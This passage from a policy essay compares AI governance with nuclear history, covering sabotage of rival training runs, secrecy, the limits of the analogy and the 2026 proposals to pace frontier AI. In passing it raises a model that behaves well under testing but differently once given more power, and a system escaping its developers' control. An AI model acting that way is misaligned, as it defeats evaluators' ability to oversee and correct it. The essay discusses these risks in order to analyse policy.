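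The threat to sabotage a rival's AI training run is in one respect more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage is a much smaller step than destroying cities and a government might really take it. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is.

In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Rehman (2025) doubts that anyone would know when the first superintelligence had been built. Even after aircraft had caught debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the evidence. A superintelligence would leave no such debris, and its own developers may recognise it only gradually. A government could therefore strike too late, or attack an ordinary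 data centre by mistake and start the war it feared.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are not encouraging either. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack Soviet weapons plants while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it considered striking China's before the first Chinese test in 1964 but decided against it. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons today, so either would take a great risk by attacking the other's data centres.

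Nuclear theory can also support protecting data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's scheme needs to remain vulnerable. Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that countries could coexist fairly peacefully if they threatened retaliation against anyone who attacked their essential AI systems. Rehman similarly suggests that the United States might declare some private laboratories off limits. Cold War ideas help to describe the choice between these policies but do not show which would be safer.

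### Secrecy and brief openings for radical plans

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, used the atomic bomb project to criticise a plan for AI safety. Some people have suggested that a leading developer could put off most of its safety work until just before it built a very powerful system, when it would know more about that system. The plan assumes that its rivals would be far enough behind to give it time for this work. In his 2022 study, Ord pointed out that Soviet spies had got through the security at Los Alamos. He expected important ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even under comparable security, so competitors would be close behind and the leader would have very little time.

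Zaidi and Dafoe also warn, drawing on the same years, that secrecy can harm an organisation's own deliberations and destroy the trust that agreements need, as it did when a few dozen officials debated the hydrogen bomb. Control of AI model weights does depend on secrecy, since a leaked file cannot be recovered. But a company can guard its weights and still publish what its models can do and how they fail, much as the General Advisory Committee wanted the government to do with the hydrogen bomb.

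This kind of secrecy is again a problem. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Outsiders cannot examine unreleased models, so they must rely on what the companies and their employees tell them.

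Zaidi and Dafoe also describe how a shock can briefly make radical plans respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, governments considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including international ownership of the nuclear industry. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived that idea for AI and other emerging technologies. They have also suggested a looser arrangement, "NPT+", that would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with shared benefits and rules on its use.

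The lesson for planners is to have proposals ready before an opportunity for agreement comes. The bombing of two cities created such an opportunity in the 1940s, but no agreement followed. Boudreaux and colleagues add that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it preserves one country's lead, as the Soviet Union believed the Baruch Plan would. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in holding back together.

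### The case against the comparison

Critics argue that the problems with chips and inspectors arise because AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which companies sell for thousands of uses. Few people would miss nuclear weapons, and even nuclear power, the main peaceful use of fission, supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn note in AI Frontiers. A country that stopped AI now would lose part of its economy, along with possible medicines and scientific discoveries.

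AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who builds it. The scientists of the Manhattan Project worked for the state in isolation, while private companies build AI in competition with one another and earn money from each new model. Rehman points out that Cold War arms control relied on governments that firmly controlled their arsenals and knew in detail what each side had. Today a government may not know what its own companies have built. He adds that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, through orders, locks and treaties, whereas AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them.

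No event has shown the dangers of AI as clearly as the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed those of nuclear weapons. The bombings showed everyone at once what the weapon did, which gave later negotiators a shared starting point. Rehman expects the effects of even a very powerful AI to appear more slowly than the bomb's did, because technologies such as electricity took decades to spread and needed many further inventions. Experts also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. In June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn called superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept, and thought it uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction.

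People can also use the nuclear comparison to justify too much government power. In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in Gruber (2026), argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. By that reasoning, if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, the government has the same incentive to destroy Anthropic.

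The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel rejects that conclusion in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He compares AI to industrialisation rather than to a bomb. Industry also made terrible weapons possible, but free societies banned or regulated particular weapons and uses instead of giving their governments control over every factory. Patel wants AI law to do the same by prohibiting acts such as cyberattacks and limiting what the government itself may do. He also argues that the government has no need to seize an AI company, because several companies can build advanced AI. He concedes that if only one organisation could build overwhelmingly powerful systems, it should not be a private company.

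Patel fears that a regulator with nuclear-style powers would become a tool for a would-be dictator. Terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threat to national security" are vague enough for an official to apply them to a model that criticises tariffs or refuses to spy on citizens. His main example is surveillance. He estimates that software could check one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold every year. The *Progressive* case gives his fear some support, since a judge stopped a magazine article because of a remote chance of "thermonuclear annihilation".

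Patel's argument depends on whether AI can cause a catastrophe or only lesser harm. Regulating a technology after it has done harm, as societies did with steam boilers and poison gas, works for AI only if people can stop and repair the damage from its first great failure. One recent discovery fits his view. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Anthropic models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and cryptographers quickly formed a group to deal with it. People would have no such chance to respond if a system escaped its developers' control for good, or if a disease engineered with AI's help killed most of mankind.

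His two arguments are also in tension. If, as he expects, almost anyone can train a model as good as today's best within a year, a ban on destructive uses has to restrain a very large number of people. Nick Bostrom's worry about easy nuclear explosions was of this kind. Yet to stop governments from using AI for mass surveillance, Patel himself hopes for a norm like the one against using nuclear weapons. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, also describes such norms as valuable. The nuclear taboo is a weak precedent for limiting surveillance, however, because governments can watch their citizens in secret but cannot hide a nuclear explosion.

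### Disagreement among the first nuclear scientists

Defenders of the comparison can answer that experts disagreed about nuclear energy too, and that some of the best-qualified were wrong to doubt it. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Six years later Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium unlikely. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told him that the bomb would never go off.

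The answer shows that a dispute among experts doesn't prove safety, but not that people can agree on restraint while the dispute lasts. Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed in 1939 partly because his colleagues thought the danger remote, and almost every nuclear institution came after the Trinity test and Hiroshima had settled that question. Even then, experts who agreed about the physics could disagree about the danger, as Bethe and Bacher did over how much the hydrogen bomb mattered. The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria did reach wide agreement before anyone had made them, but hardly anyone was earning money from them.

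A nuclear test also showed clearly whether a bomb worked. No single test could settle whether AI is dangerous, because a model that behaves well when tested may behave differently when people give it more power. The disagreement over AI could therefore last longer than the one over fission did, even if AI's capabilities are obvious.

### The proposals of 2026

Calls to slow AI grew much stronger in the second half of 2026. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems improve AI. The signatories were asking for the means to restrain development rather than for restraint itself. Similarly, the Geneva meeting of experts in 1958 worked out how to detect nuclear tests before governments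 had agreed to ban them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace on 12 September. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government could block training or release.

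The wait would restrain research and development directly. The power to block a training run is the part of these proposals closest to the thermonuclear test ban that Vannevar Bush suggested in 1952. Like the first test of a hydrogen bomb, a large training run is a single expensive event whose result nobody knows for certain until it is over. The big difference is that other countries could detect a ten-megaton explosion from far away, but would need access or good intelligence to know what a data centre was training.

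Amodei rejects a complete stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Strauss made a similar argument to Truman about the hydrogen bomb. Amodei also believes in leading by example. He says Anthropic's responsible practices attract recruits and customers, so competitors copy them. The majority of the General Advisory Committee had also hoped to set an example, and Acheson asked how that would persuade a hostile government. Amodei's approach may work on companies that hire from the same pool of engineers, but it gives the Chinese government little reason to follow. He therefore wants talks with China alongside continued export controls on chips, which limit the technology's spread. The two may be hard to combine, since China could see the controls as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

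In 1949 outside advisers opposed a weapon that the government came to want, whereas in 2026 AI developers are asking the government to limit them, which gives critics reason to question their motives. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates usually reply that small models anyone can download and alter are dangerous too.

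Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Critics of Asilomar had likewise complained that the scientists who wanted to do the research wrote its rules. Both objections are good reasons to give the decisions to a public body and to exempt small developers whose models pose little risk, though neither shows that the danger is imaginary.

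Anthropic has already accepted some restraint, and Amodei confirmed that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman went further in principle, proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These steps remain voluntary, and by early December VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement.

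The talks between the United States and China have mainly concerned accidents and the use of AI. After a state visit in September, the White House announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel resembles the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel can keep an accident from turning into a war, but it does not slow research. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

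| Proposal or step in 2026 | Kind of restraint | Nearest nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Development, by preparing the tools | Geneva experts, 1958 |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Research and development | None |
| Government power to block training | Development, and something like testing | Proposed thermonuclear test ban, 1952 |
| Government power to block release | Spread and use | None |
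| Export controls on chips | Spread | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| US-China channel for incidents, September | Use, by preventing mistakes | Washington–Moscow direct line, 1963 |
| US-China talks on human control, November | Use | Promises never to fight a nuclear war |

This programme's measures on research and development would prevent the most, but so far they are only requests or voluntary acts by individual companies. Governments have made the most progress on limiting spread and preventing mistakes, as they did with nuclear weapons, but even these commitments are weak. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that promise.
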